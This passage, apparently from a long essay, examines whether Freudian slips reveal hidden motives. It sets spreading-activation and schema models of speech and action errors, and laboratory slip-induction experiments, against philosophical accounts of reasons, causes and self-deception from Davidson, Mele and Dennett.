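The president says "closed" in about 1.8 per cent of sittings, or once in 56, and the calculation includes no motive. If we add an unrelated word with an activation of 0.1, he says it only about once in 8,000 sittings. So the competition explains why an error here would probably be "closed" rather than an arbitrary word. If the temperature rises to 0.2, he says "closed" about 12 per cent of the time with the same activations.

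The student was therefore right that the slip doesn't require ambivalence. She was also right that opposites are close together in the store of words speakers choose from, which is all her argument needs. The evidence for this closeness is reasonably good.

The power surge is the weaker part of her story, because nothing breaks down in the calculation. The same process gives the right word 98 times in a hundred and the wrong word the other two. A lost sign also explains only opposites, but speakers sometimes say "toes" for "fingers", and no single sign turns one into the other. Competition can explain both errors, because any word that shares enough meaning with the right one will be active to some extent. It can also explain why some slips resemble the intended word in both sound and meaning, since a word can receive activity from both.

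The calculation also gives an answer, though not a satisfying one, to why the slip happened when it did. The day the president said "closed" need not have been different from any other. If he runs a small risk of error each time he opens a sitting, he will eventually make one, and no further fact explains why it happened at that sitting and not the one before. Freud would have called this an accident, and it may be one, even though the process that led to it is orderly.

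But the calculation shows only that such a slip is possible without a motive, not how often people make it. Setting "closed" to about 0.31 gives a rate of one in a thousand, and other choices would give almost any rate. To estimate the real rate, we would need a count of openings and errors, which nobody has for the Austrian parliament.

### Habits that take over

Freud counted clumsy and absent-minded actions among his faulty functions, so a rival theory has to cover them too. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about a thousand incidents, roughly 200 of them from his own collection. He explains slips of action much as Dell explains slips of speech. His theory uses *schemas*, which are stored units of knowledge that can control a sequence of movements. The intention to drive home activates one large schema, which activates smaller ones for steering, braking and following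 the route. Each smaller schema takes effect when it is active enough and the surroundings match its conditions. The driver can therefore talk to a passenger and still get home.

Norman divides slips into three classes, according to where this process goes wrong. In the first class, the error occurs when a person forms the intention. Someone who specifies an action too loosely may put the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup of the same width, or throw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Norman also includes typing text into a computer that is waiting for commands, but under the definitions used here that is a mistake, not a slip, because it rests on a false belief about the machine.

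In Norman's second class of slips, the wrong schema becomes active or the right one fades. One man who meant to telephone a secretary dialled the room number in front of him instead. Another person stood looking into the refrigerator, having forgotten why.

In the third class, a schema is properly active but takes effect at the wrong moment or not at all. A runner who was counting his steps decided to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead. She greeted him first, and he replied "Thirty-three".

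The best-known slip in the second class is the *capture error*, in which a well-practised sequence takes over from the intended one. In one of Norman's examples, he intends to drive to the fish shop, but most of the route is the same as his route home. If the schema for turning off isn't active enough when he reaches the turning, he drives home instead. In 1890, William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to change for dinner, took off their clothes and got into bed. After playing cards, Norman was counting pages at a copying machine and found himself counting "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King".

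The British psychologist James Reason collected many such errors by asking people to keep diaries. In one study, 35 volunteers each reported just under one slip a day on average. They could record only the slips they noticed, so the true figure was probably higher. In one of Reason's examples, a man went to get his car out but stopped in the back porch to put on his boots and gardening jacket.

In Reason's account, which Norman quotes, a familiar routine is most likely to intrude when a person has used it often and recently and is attending to something else. Following an unusual plan requires attention at the point where it departs from the habit, and without that attention the habit continues by default.

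If habit is the main cause of capture errors, they should run mainly from the rarer action to the more common one. A driver on the way to the fish shop may end up at home, but a driver on the way home should hardly ever end up at the fish shop, even if he badly wants fish. One could still explain the earlier cases by wishes, and suggest that the man would rather have been gardening or that James's diners dreaded their guests. But if wishes were the main cause, errors should run in both directions, depending on what the person wanted that day.

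A habitual action can also continue while the person knows it is a mistake. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes someone who planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, but who locked it and then fastened the chain, "all the while thinking that it wasn't what I wanted to do". If the person usually fastened the chain after locking the door, that routine would explain the action without the hidden wish that a Freudian might infer. The person's awareness may have come too late, or had too little influence, to stop the movement.

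More often people don't notice the slip, and Norman has an explanation for this too. A man driving a van wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror, but asked her to adjust the window. When she asked what he meant, he repeated "window" several times. Norman suggests that the driver was checking only whether he had pronounced the word properly, which he had. To catch the error, he needed to compare the word with what he had meant. The same failure would explain why the Austrian president needed the members' laughter to alert him. He had pronounced "closed" properly, so he could have missed the error without hiding anything from himself.

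### Making coffee with a damaged model

Norman's theory was too general to test in detail because he described it only in words. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned a version of it into a computer program that makes coffee. Its schemas form a hierarchy, with "prepare coffee" above "add sugar", which is above actions such as "pick up" and "pour". A schema gains activity from the one above it and from objects in view, and suppresses its competitors. When the program works normally, it completes the task in a sensible order.

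Cooper and Shallice then disturbed the program in several ways. It left out steps when they weakened the influence of higher schemas on lower ones, and repeated steps when they weakened the suppression between competing schemas. People make both errors when distracted. Patients with *action disorganisation syndrome*, which can follow damage to the front of the brain, make them much more often.

One such patient, known as HH, allowed researchers to film 28 of his breakfasts in hospital. While making coffee, he put oatmeal into the mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each. He recognised these objects without difficulty. It is hard to think of a wish that would explain putting oatmeal in coffee nine times, but a weakened plan, combined with having other things nearby that can go into a mug, explains it fairly well. Cooper and Shallice report that their damaged program behaved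 broadly like such patients.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, thought the earlier program had too much of the answer built into it. They instead trained a neural network, which is a set of simple connected units whose connections change with practice. At each step, the network received a description of the object in view and the object in hand, and had to produce the next action. It learned to make coffee, which took 37 steps in one version of the task, and tea. It had no unit for "coffee" or "add sugar". It kept track of its place in a task through *recurrent* connections, which carry the network's previous internal state into the next step.

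Botvinick and Plaut disturbed only those connections by adding random noise to their signals, using a little to represent distraction and a lot to represent brain damage. With mild noise, the network mostly performed each part of a task correctly but then went on to the wrong part. It omitted or repeated whole parts, or drifted from making one drink to making the other and added cream to tea. With heavier noise, its behaviour became fragmented and omissions made up a growing share of its errors, as they do in more severely affected patients. Botvinick and Plaut point out that the hierarchical program had not reproduced that pattern. Without special additions, it had also failed to repeat a whole subtask after doing something else in between, as some patients do.

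The network also predicted, surprisingly, that ordinary people would make more errors at the next decision if they were interrupted in the middle of a subtask than if they were interrupted at the end of it, just before the decision. Adding sugar is the same for tea and coffee, so the network's internal states for the two drinks are very similar during that step, and a little noise can turn one into the other. The error becomes visible only after the sugar is in, when the network has to choose the next step. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed the prediction by interrupting people who were repeatedly making coffee. This is stronger evidence for the model than a match with known errors, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit a result that did not yet exist.

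In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) argued that goals and schemas help cause routine behaviour, and objected that Botvinick and Plaut had reduced them to by-products. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that these critics had mistaken superficial details of their program for its theoretical claims.

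The disagreement affects what we can infer about intentions from an error. If the hierarchical program adds cream to tea, we can look for a coffee schema that has taken control, but the network has no separate goal of making coffee, only an internal state that has drifted. An observer could not tell which had happened just by seeing cream in the tea.

### What the models leave open

All these models predict kinds and rates of error much better than particular errors. They can predict that a distracted person will probably repeat a step or follow a habit, and that a wrong noun will probably replace another noun, but seldom which noun. In one slip Norman collected, the speaker said "You need a pencil to turn that slot" and meant a coin. Norman admits that his theory allows for such an error but doesn't explain why the word was "pencil". He thinks the circumstances, the speaker's thoughts at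 the time, or even a clinical analysis of the speaker might explain it.

The models also leave room for motives. A similar meaning, a recent conversation or a worry can activate an item, and the mathematics is the same in each case. Fromkin allows that a speaker may say "like" instead of "hate" because of either a random error or "unconscious wishes", and leaves the wishes for others to explain. In *Attention to Action*, which sets out the theory behind the coffee program, Norman and Shallice include motivation among the influences on schemas. They treat it as a slow influence that favours a person's long-term goals, which is quite different from a repressed thought that breaks into a sentence.

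Thieffry and colleagues go further and compare spreading activation with Freud's own claim that slips occur when attention relaxes and an "uninhibited stream of associations" comes into action. The two ideas are similar, but Dell's associations run between any words that share meaning or sound, whether or not the speaker has feelings about them. Freud's theory also requires that what the speaker wants or fears regularly changes which item the speaker produces.

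One of Norman's own slips may have had both a motive and a cause in the words themselves. While leading a conference discussion, he said that a speaker had told the audience nothing about the "reputation" of the information, when he meant its "representation". He admits that a Freudian reading is easy, since he had doubts about the speaker's reputation. But the two words also begin and end alike, and both are nouns that would fit the sentence grammatically. Norman concludes that most slips have several causes. His doubts may have made this one more likely, but he might also have made it about a speaker he admired.

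## Experiments on whether a motive can shape a slip

An experimenter can test whether a motive shapes slips by giving some people a particular worry, leaving others without it, and counting how often each group makes a slip that fits the worry. Grünbaum asked for this kind of comparison. It can't be made for Norman's slip, because nobody can go back and give him a speaker he admired to see whether he would still say "reputation". The experiment tests a mixed view, more modest than Freud's, in which speech can go wrong without a motive, but a motive can make one wrong word more likely by adding to its activation.

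This idea dates from the start of the dispute. According to *Speech errors*, Meringer and Mayer thought three things could interfere with a speaker's sentence: other parts of the same sentence, another way of wording the same thought, and a thought the speaker didn't intend to express. The president's wish to go home would be an example of the third.

Freud gave motives a larger role, treating distraction and strong associations only as conditions that make slips more likely. Reason (2000) writes in *Freudian slips revisited* that many psychologists would disagree with Freud about what causes a slip, because habit alone could cause one. In Dell's model, ordinary activation is enough to produce a slip, and a wish could add a little more activation.

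### What a small wish would do

Suppose the president's wish adds 0.1 to the activation of "closed" in the earlier toy calculation, which takes it from 0.6 to 0.7. "Open" stays at 1.0 and the temperature at 0.1:

$$P(\text{closed}\mid\text{wish})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1.0-0.7)/0.1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{3}}\approx 0.047$$

The slip rate rises from about 1.8 per cent to 4.7 per cent, so reluctant presidents get about 47 openings in a thousand wrong instead of 18. If the wish never prevents a slip, 29 of those 47, or about 62 per cent, would not have happened without the wish.

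But nobody could sort the 47 slips into the 29 and the 18, because the president says "closed" in all of them. Free association wouldn't help either, since the men who made the slips all want to go home.

With these numbers, the slip is about 2.6 times as likely with the wish as without it. If one president in five dreads a given sitting, hearing the slip should raise our estimate of the chance that this president dreads it from 20 to about 40 per cent. Tiredness would make slips more common but weaker evidence of a wish. At a temperature of 0.2, the wish raises the slip rate from about 12 to 18 per cent, and only about 35 per cent of the reluctant presidents' slips depend on it.

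All this assumes that a concern adds something to the competition, which only an experiment can establish. The kind of concern also matters. A speaker may have a subject on his mind, or he may be deliberately holding something back, as the vicar was with the rude word. He may also have repressed a thought and be unaware of it. Freud's theory requires suppression or repression, so an experiment could show that preoccupations affect slips without testing most of his theory.

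### How to make people slip

Slips are too rare for an experimenter to wait for them. People make about one slip per thousand words, according to Language Log's *Freudian slip of the week* (2024), which reproduces lecture notes by the linguist Mark Liberman. In the 1970s the psychologists Michael Motley and Bernard Baars therefore developed a way to provoke *spoonerisms*, in which a speaker swaps sounds between words. They called the method Spoonerisms of Laboratory-Induced Predisposition, or SLIP.

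Participants see a series of word pairs, read most of them silently, and say a pair aloud only when signaled. In Liberman's example, they see "dart board", "dust bin" and "duck bill", and are then signaled to say "barn door". In each of the first three pairs, the first word starts with *d* and the second with *b*, so a participant who has fallen into that pattern may say "darn bore". Nooteboom and Quené (2008) report that Motley and Baars found that this preparation made spoonerisms much more likely.

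Liberman says that people make spoonerisms on about 10 to 15 per cent of the prepared pairs. Thieffry and colleagues list lower rates from other laboratories, between 0.7 and 6.5 per cent, and their own was about 1 per cent. When they asked Motley about this, he suspected that the switch to computers had removed a helpful rhythm. His original machine, a rotating memory drum, made a regular "ka-chunk" that worked like a metronome.

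The technique lets the experimenter decide in advance what the slip will mean. For example, "shad bock" can turn into "bad shock", and "tool kits" into "cool tits". Every participant sees the same words after the same kind of preparation, so if frightened people say "bad shock" more often than calm people, the sounds of the words can't explain the difference.

A drawback of these experiments is that a spoonerism may be a poor substitute for the slips Freud cared about. Scientific American distinguishes an accidental swap of sounds from a Freudian slip, which people traditionally take to reveal an unintended idea. The president chose the wrong word rather than swapping sounds, and nobody had primed him with three other sentences ending in "closed".

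A participant may also misread the pair and then correctly say what he thinks he saw. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* describes early results suggesting that people may often misread the words in this kind of task, and concludes that the task doesn't test speech production alone. Psych Your Mind (2011), a psychology blog, describes "bad shock" as a misreading. It would still be interesting if a worry changed what people see, and Freud wrote about misreading too. But that would not show that the worry interfered with speech.

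### The threat of a shock

Motley and Baars used the technique to test Freud's claim on men in 1979. They attached one group to fake electrodes and told them they might receive mild electric shocks if they did badly. Another group met a female experimenter in provocative clothes. Babbel's *Spoonerisms, Mondegreens And Other Common Language Errors* describes a control group, who met a middle-aged professor and faced no threat.

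The men who expected shocks made more slips about electricity, such as "bad shock". The men with the female experimenter made more sexual slips, such as "fast passion" for "past fashion". General fear or excitement can't easily explain this, because it should have increased both kinds of slip in both groups. According to Babbel, the men with the female experimenter also made no more slips overall than the control group. If so, the situation changed which slips they made without increasing the number, whereas the toy wish increased it. This would be an answer to Freud's question of why a speaker says one wrong word rather than another.

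It is less clear that a motive caused the slips. The men with electrodes had just heard about shocks, and hearing a word makes it easier to say soon afterwards, whether or not it is frightening. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of hearing about shocks, the experimenters would have needed another group who heard the same explanation but knew the machine would stay off. The sexual condition is better evidence of a motive, because the men's instructions presumably didn't mention sex. But a man may be thinking about sex without wanting to say anything about it.

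Natural slips raise the same difficulty. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *Language Production and Perception* include one by President Gerald Ford, who toasted Egypt's President Sadat and "the great people of Israel" before correcting himself. An American president at dinner with Sadat had good reason to be thinking about Israel, which is enough to explain why the word was available without assuming a secret preference for the Israelis.

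Baars and Motley also looked for differences between people. In *Personality and Situational Influences upon Verbal Slips* (1979), they and Camden started from evidence that speakers check a sequence of sounds before saying it, and stop it if it breaks the rules of their language. They reasoned that if Freud was right, this check should also respond to what the words mean, in a way that depends on the speaker's personality and situation. They reported that their results supported this prediction. Testing it comes closer to Freud's claim than testing the threat of a shock, because it concerns what a particular person brings to the situation.

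### Trouble repeating the result

Liberman concludes from the 1979 experiment that some slips do reveal unexpressed thoughts, although he thinks that many, perhaps most, do not. Baars later became more cautious. *Some caveats on testing the Freudian Slip Hypothesis*, which he published with other colleagues in 1992, describes systematic attempts that failed to repeat the effect. Baars had helped to invent the technique and had published the original result, so neither hostility to the hypothesis nor inexperience with the method is likely to explain the failures.

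A real effect can be hard to replicate when slips are rare. Suppose two groups each have 300 chances to make a sexual slip. If the control group slips 2 per cent of the time and the provocative situation doubles that rate, we should expect 6 slips and 12. Chance often produces a gap of that size, so a standard significance test would miss the doubling about seven times in ten. With a control rate of 12 per cent, we should expect 36 slips and 72, and the test would nearly always detect the difference.

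So the failed attempts don't prove that concerns have no effect on slips. But low slip rates also make the original finding less certain. A few extra slips in the predicted group can look like an effect, and researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked than one that didn't.

Bröder and Bredenkamp (1996), in *SLIP-Technik, Prozeßdissoziationsmodell und multinomiale Modellierung*, proposed two statistical methods for analysing such data. They described the methods as new tools for proving Freudian slips experimentally, but ended that description with a question mark, so they evidently did not regard the matter as settled seventeen years after the shock experiment.

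Both methods treat a response as the outcome of several hidden processes, and estimate how often each process operates from the number of responses of each kind. A simple version for slips might have two ways to go wrong. Let *b* be the chance that a speaker slips without any help from the concern, and *c* the chance that the concern produces the slip when the speaker would otherwise have been right. Then:

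$$P(\text{slip}\mid\text{concern})=b+(1-b)\,c$$

A researcher can estimate *b* from the control group and then *c* from the other group. In the toy calculation, *b* is 0.018 and the slip rate with the wish is 0.047, so *c* is about 0.03. She can therefore estimate how much a concern contributes across a whole group, even though she can't say which slips it caused. If the data fit just as well with *c* at zero, she has no reason to include the concern.

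### Slips that people stop themselves making

A motive can also prevent a slip. Motley and his colleagues reported in 1981 and 1982 that people made fewer slips on phrases such as "tool kits", where the slip would have been taboo, than on phrases where it would have been harmless. They proposed that speakers have an automatic editor, which checks what they are about to say and blocks socially inappropriate words. If so, a wish to avoid embarrassment helps prevent improper slips rather than cause them.

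Slips with no embarrassing content also provide evidence for some sort of editor. In 1975, Baars and colleagues found that people suppressed nonsense errors when a list contained both real words and nonsense. When the list contained only nonsense, they suppressed errors that formed real words. Nooteboom and Quené explain how this would support Levelt's theory of monitoring, since a speaker who checks whether each item is a word could adapt the check to the list. But *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* reports that including real words in a list increased real-word errors and did not reduce nonsense errors, although an editor should have reduced them.

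The taboo results are mixed as well. As Thieffry and colleagues recount, Severens and colleagues found in 2011 that people made about as many taboo slips as neutral ones. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues found fewer taboo slips in 2020. In the 2011 study, the electrical activity of people's brains differed between taboo and neutral pairs shortly after the signal to speak, even when they said the pair correctly. Severens and colleagues took this as direct evidence that people had formed the taboo error silently and corrected it. In 2012 they linked the inhibition of taboo words to the right inferior frontal gyrus, which also seems to help people stop a movement.

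Counting spoken slips can't settle whether a motive shapes them. A preoccupation could make people form a slip more often, but they could also catch it more often before speaking, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose people silently form a neutral slip on 2 per cent of trials and catch 10 per cent of those slips. They will say it on 1.8 per cent of trials. If they form a taboo slip on 3 per cent of trials because it is on their minds more, but catch 40 per cent of those slips, they will also say it on 1.8 per cent. Liberman suggests that a wish or fear might instead exempt a word from the usual editing, in which case people would say it more often without forming it more often.

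### Thirty-seven slips in Brussels

Thieffry and her colleagues made the most detailed recent attempt to test Freud's theory. They gave 55 psychology students a French version of the SLIP task, which they presented as a memory test. Each student had to say 64 prepared pairs aloud. A slip could turn half of the pairs into something taboo and the other half into something harmless, as when *mauve phare* ("purple lighthouse") becomes *fauve mare* ("wildcat pond"). A separate group of 120 people had rated how taboo the phrases were.

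In 3,520 trials, the students made 37 slips, 21 taboo and 16 neutral, and the difference was not significant. Most of the slips were partial, with only one sound out of place, and 33 of the 55 students made no slips.

We can learn very little from the difference between 21 taboo slips and 16 neutral ones. Even if we treat the slips as independent, the true rate of taboo slips could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.5 times the rate of neutral ones. An editor could have blocked a quarter of taboo slips, or taboo slips could be twice as likely as neutral ones. The real uncertainty is greater, because the slips were not independent. Three word pairs produced 17 of the 21 taboo slips, and one of those pairs produced nine. Thieffry and colleagues note that the sounds in that pair, *b* and *p*, are very similar and probably made it easy to get wrong. All three pairs led to phrases about the penis,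 but four other pairs on the same subject produced no slips, so the subject can't have been enough to cause a slip.

The students' silences were more one-sided, with 30 on taboo trials and only 7 on neutral ones. Thieffry and colleagues suggest that the students may have held back slips they were about to make. One student produced 13 of the 37 silences soon after blurting out a taboo phrase. Without that student, the counts are 20 and 4. These counts still fit the idea of an inner editor that blocks taboo slips, but they come from only 11 people.

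French speakers may also be unusually good at anticipating such slips. The University of Pennsylvania notes describe a centuries-old French joke, the *contrepet*, in which an innocent phrase turns obscene if the listener swaps two sounds. In the study by Thieffry and colleagues, raters judged even the innocent versions of the taboo pairs slightly more taboo than the others.

The more ambitious part of the study concerned *defences*, the psychoanalytic term for ways of warding off unwelcome thoughts or tension. Freud distinguished a primary process, which follows loose associations, from a secondary process, which inhibits them. Thieffry and colleagues treated both as defences and measured each with a short test. In the first, the students said which of two geometrical figures was more like a third. Choosing a figure with the same parts in a different arrangement counted as primary process.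 In the second, they matched a word such as *note* with either *tonne*, which has its sounds in reverse, or an unrelated word such as *barbe*. Choosing the unrelated word counted as avoiding ambiguous language, and so as inhibition.

Together, the two scores explained 30 per cent of the variance in the number of slips according to the study's summary, and 25.7 per cent according to its detailed results. These figures measure how much of the variation between students in the number of slips was accounted for by the scores, not the proportion of slips that were defensive. Since most students made no slips, a few who made two or three could have strongly influenced the result.

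The same scores didn't predict silences or other wrong answers, so they probably weren't just measuring carelessness. But both tests measure something besides defence. A student who avoids matching *note* with *tonne* may handle the sounds of words differently, and that could affect how often she swaps sounds when speaking, even without an unwelcome thought.

The students also filled in the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a questionnaire that identifies people who deny common faults, such as ever having taken advantage of someone. Thieffry and colleagues used it to measure defensiveness. The 30 students with higher scores made 26 slips, 16 of them taboo, while the other 25 made 11, 5 of them taboo. This is the study's best evidence that holding something back can make it more likely to come out, because the students most concerned with appearing proper made more taboo slips.

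This evidence is still thin. The students' answers to the questions were not very consistent with one another. Their reliability was 0.49, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Thieffry and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, since reliability was 0.75 in a survey of 958 people. The difference in total slips was significant in a test for an effect in the predicted direction only (*p* = 0.025), but borderline in a test for an effect in either direction (*p* = 0.050). Most of the 16 taboo slips came from a few phrases that were easy to mispronounce.

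### From holding back to repression

The two tests of primary and secondary process predicted neutral slips but not taboo slips, although if defences produce slips, we might expect their effects to be clearest in the taboo ones. Thieffry and colleagues propose an explanation that preserves Freud's theory. People know an obscene phrase is taboo, so they suppress it knowingly, or nearly so, just before they speak, whereas repression deals with private meanings. A phrase about a purple lighthouse is neutral to most people but might be unbearable to someone who once had a terrible experience in a lighthouse.

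*Laboratory induced slips*, a 2025 conference poster by Thieffry, Fernandes and colleagues, presents this division more firmly, treating taboo slips as evidence of suppression and neutral slips as evidence of repression. It also gives the figure of 25.7 per cent for the neutral slips alone, although the 2023 article gives it for all 37.

The explanation is possible, but it came after the result, and the study doesn't test it. The experimenters didn't know what lighthouses meant to any of the students. They knew only that students with certain scores made more neutral slips, which a difference in how people process sounds would also produce. If taboo slips had correlated with the defence scores and neutral slips had not, a Freudian could have explained that at least as easily.

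*Only Chance and Circumstances?* (Poscheschnik and Crepaldi, 2022), a broader review covering experimental psychology, accidents and psychotherapy, is more favourable to Freud. It concludes that the research seems to support psychodynamic hypotheses "to some extent". Those hypotheses include repression and unconscious conflict, but also associative links and conditions that make errors easier. Dell could accept the last two without giving up any of his own account, so the overall support may come from the parts that nobody disputes. The University of Pennsylvania notes are more critical of Freud, because very few slips in collections of natural errors show any sign of a repressed fear or desire. However, a repressed desire might leave no sign that a linguist would notice, so this is stronger evidence against Freud's examples being typical than against repression itself.

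A current concern can plausibly bias a slip. The 1979 experiment found this effect, and any theory in which words compete would predict it, but the failed replications leave its size and reliability in doubt. The evidence that suppressing a thought makes a slip more likely is much weaker and comes mainly from the 21 taboo slips in Brussels. The evidence for an editor shows that people hold words back, but it doesn't show that doing so makes slips more likely.

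No experiment here tests whether a repressed thought causes slips. Participants who were frightened with electrodes knew what they were afraid of. Testing a repressed thought would be much harder. Researchers would have to identify a thought that a participant has but doesn't know about, before the slip and without interpreting the slip. They would then have to show that the participant makes more slips about that thought than about others, and more than people who don't have it.

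## Whether one error can have both a mechanism and a motive

Suppose an experiment met all of Grünbaum's demands and showed that reluctant presidents say "closed" more often than willing ones. A psychologist could still describe each slip without mentioning reluctance. They could say that "closed" had an activation of 0.7 and "open" had 1.0, and that the weaker word won this time by chance. If that description is complete, reluctance seems to have no role in causing the slip, so the motive and the mechanism seem to be competing explanations.

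The usual view is that one error can have both, because a mechanism and a motive answer different questions. A lift may stop at the third floor both because a relay cut the power to its motor and because a passenger pressed 3. The relay explains how the lift stopped, the passenger's choice explains why it stopped there, and neither explanation makes the other false.

But the two answers need not both be true. The relay could fail by chance at the third floor when a passenger wanted that floor but hadn't yet pressed anything. His wish would match the result without explaining it. So even if an error can have both a mechanism and a motive, we still have to find out whether a particular error does.

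### Reasons for what people do, causes for what goes wrong

Some philosophers have drawn a much sharper line between the two kinds of explanation. In *The Concept of Motivation*, Peters (1958) argued that we explain what people do by their purposes and the rules they follow, and look for causes mainly when something goes wrong. If someone asks why the president stood up and counted the members present, the answer is that he wanted to open the sitting and that presidents open sittings this way. A report on his nerves and muscles would not answer the question. We ask what *made* him say something only if he mistakenly declares the sitting closed.

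This fits ordinary speech quite well. We ask for a man's reason for resigning, but what made him drop the vase. It also explains why a power surge sounds like a sensible explanation of the president's slip but would sound absurd as an explanation of all the sittings he opened correctly.

The president's wish is harder to classify. It was not his reason for saying "closed", because he didn't say the word to send the members home. If the wish had any effect, it was a cause, like tiredness, rather than a reason. But unlike tiredness, the wish is about something, the sitting, and its content matches the error.

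Donald Davidson rejected the line between reasons and causes in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, he starts from the fact that we may have many reasons for doing something and act on only one. Suppose the president adjourns a debate. The members are hungry, and he also can't stand the next speaker. Either reason would make sense of the adjournment, but perhaps he adjourned only because of the hunger. According to the course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson saw no real alternative to taking this "because" to mean that one reason caused the action and the other didn't.

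Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that calling reasons causes doesn't help us determine which reason a person acted on. That is true, but Davidson could accept it, since his claim is about what we mean when we say that somebody acted for a reason. We still need a way to find out which of the president's reasons was the cause.

Davidson's essay also shows how one event can have several descriptions. A man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. He performs one action, but he turns on the light intentionally and alerts the burglar unintentionally. In the same way, the president intentionally addressed the House and unintentionally declared it closed.

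Davidson later argued that every mental event is also a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. If he was right, the president's wish was also an event in the president's brain, and that event may have helped to activate "closed". The wish and the activation would then be parts of one causal process, which we can describe in mental or physical terms.

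### A wish that causes without being a reason

A desire can cause someone to do what they wanted to do without being their reason for doing it. In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought unnerves him so badly that he lets go. His desire caused this, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* discusses this as the problem of *deviant causal chains*, in which a reason causes the right behaviour in the wrong way. If the president's wish made "closed" more likely, his slip was much like the climber's letting go.

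In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson argued that irrationality involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes. A man may believe that a lump on his neck is harmless because he wants it to be. His desire causes the belief but is not evidence for it. Causes of this kind are familiar when two people are involved. In Davidson's example, someone who wants a visitor to enter his garden grows a beautiful flower there, and the visitor comes in to look at it. The gardener's desire caused the visit but was not the visitor's reason for coming.

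Davidson concluded that something similar must happen inside one person. Amen explains in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* that Davidson thought we could not understand irrationality without supposing that the mind is divided. John Heil objected that this picture of the mind is implausible, and that other models explain irrationality without division. Amen defends Davidson, but his definition of irrationality is useful whether or not the mind has parts.

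This account adds a category between acting for a reason and mere malfunction, for motives that cause an error without being reasons for it. The president has a reason for rising to open the sitting. If random noise then makes him say "closed", the error has neither a reason nor a motive. If his wish for the sitting to be over makes "closed" more likely, that wish is a motive for the error but not a reason for saying the word. Peters's division would group the wish with the noise.

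But Freud needs more than this middle category, because it would also include a worry that merely distracted the young man from Virgil, whatever the worry was about.

### How a desire can bias a belief

Self-deception seems to require more than an accidental cause. On the traditional view, a man deceives himself much as he would deceive somebody else. For example, he knows his wife is having an affair, intends to make himself believe that she isn't, and succeeds. He must then believe both things at once, and his plan must work on him even though he made it. One way this could be possible is if his mind is divided.

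In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), the philosopher Alfred Mele argues that a desire can bias how someone gathers and weighs evidence without any intention to deceive himself. He thinks most self-deception works this way. The husband hopes his wife is faithful, so he puts her late evenings down to work. He easily remembers her affectionate moments and never gets round to checking her story. On Mele's account, this counts as self-deception if the resulting belief is false, his biased treatment of the evidence led to it in the ordinary way, and his evidence favoured the opposite conclusion, even if he never believed she was having an affair.

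Mele draws on a psychological theory in which people test ideas so as to avoid the errors that would cost them most. A simple version, with invented numbers, shows how this can work. Let *p* be the probability of an affair on the available evidence, *a* the cost of wrongly believing in it, and *b* the cost of wrongly dismissing it. Believing in the affair has the lower expected cost when:

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}$$

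If a false suspicion would hurt the husband four times as much as misplaced trust, he will believe in an affair only if its probability is above 80 per cent. A neighbour who would mind both errors equally will believe in it if the probability is above 50 per cent. When the evidence makes an affair 70 per cent likely, the neighbour believes in it and the husband doesn't, although neither has tried to deceive anyone.

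The husband's error is a mistake rather than a slip, but it shows that a desire can lead to an error through an ordinary process, without a second person inside him planning it. A wish could affect the president's choice of words just as simply.

A defender of Freud who takes this route has to give up Freud's view that a slip is a compromise between two intentions. A wish that adds a little activation to "closed" is not an intention to say it, just as the husband's hope is not an intention to deceive himself.

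### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. His *True Believers* (1981) compares this method with two others. In the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

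In the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Most people play against a chess computer this way. They don't know how its program works, but they expect it not to give away its queen for nothing. Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

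The method predicts what would be rational, so it can't predict that someone will make a senseless error. Dennett accepted this, and wrote that the assumptions of intentional explanation prevent it from accounting for lapses. In a footnote he admitted that we do predict them. For example, a spectator at a chess match might whisper that a player will forget about the knight as soon as his opponent moves the queen. Dennett considered such predictions rough generalisations about human weakness, and thought that a rigorous version would belong to the design or physical stance.

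He goes further in *True Believers*, saying that when people appear to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. On this view, the question of what the husband *really* believes about his wife may have no answer.

### The boy with the wrong change

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) describes a neighbour's boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives him too little change. Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat a customer out of two cents. He uses the example to reject Dennett's claim that, when a prediction based on rationality fails, we first look for an unusual belief or desire that would make the behaviour rational after all.

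Dennett took up the example in a reply. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back 11 cents. When the customer points this out, we expect the boy to look surprised, perhaps to blush, and to hand over two more cents. We expect this because we think he believed the change was right and did not want to cheat. Beliefs and desires therefore explain much of what happens around the error.

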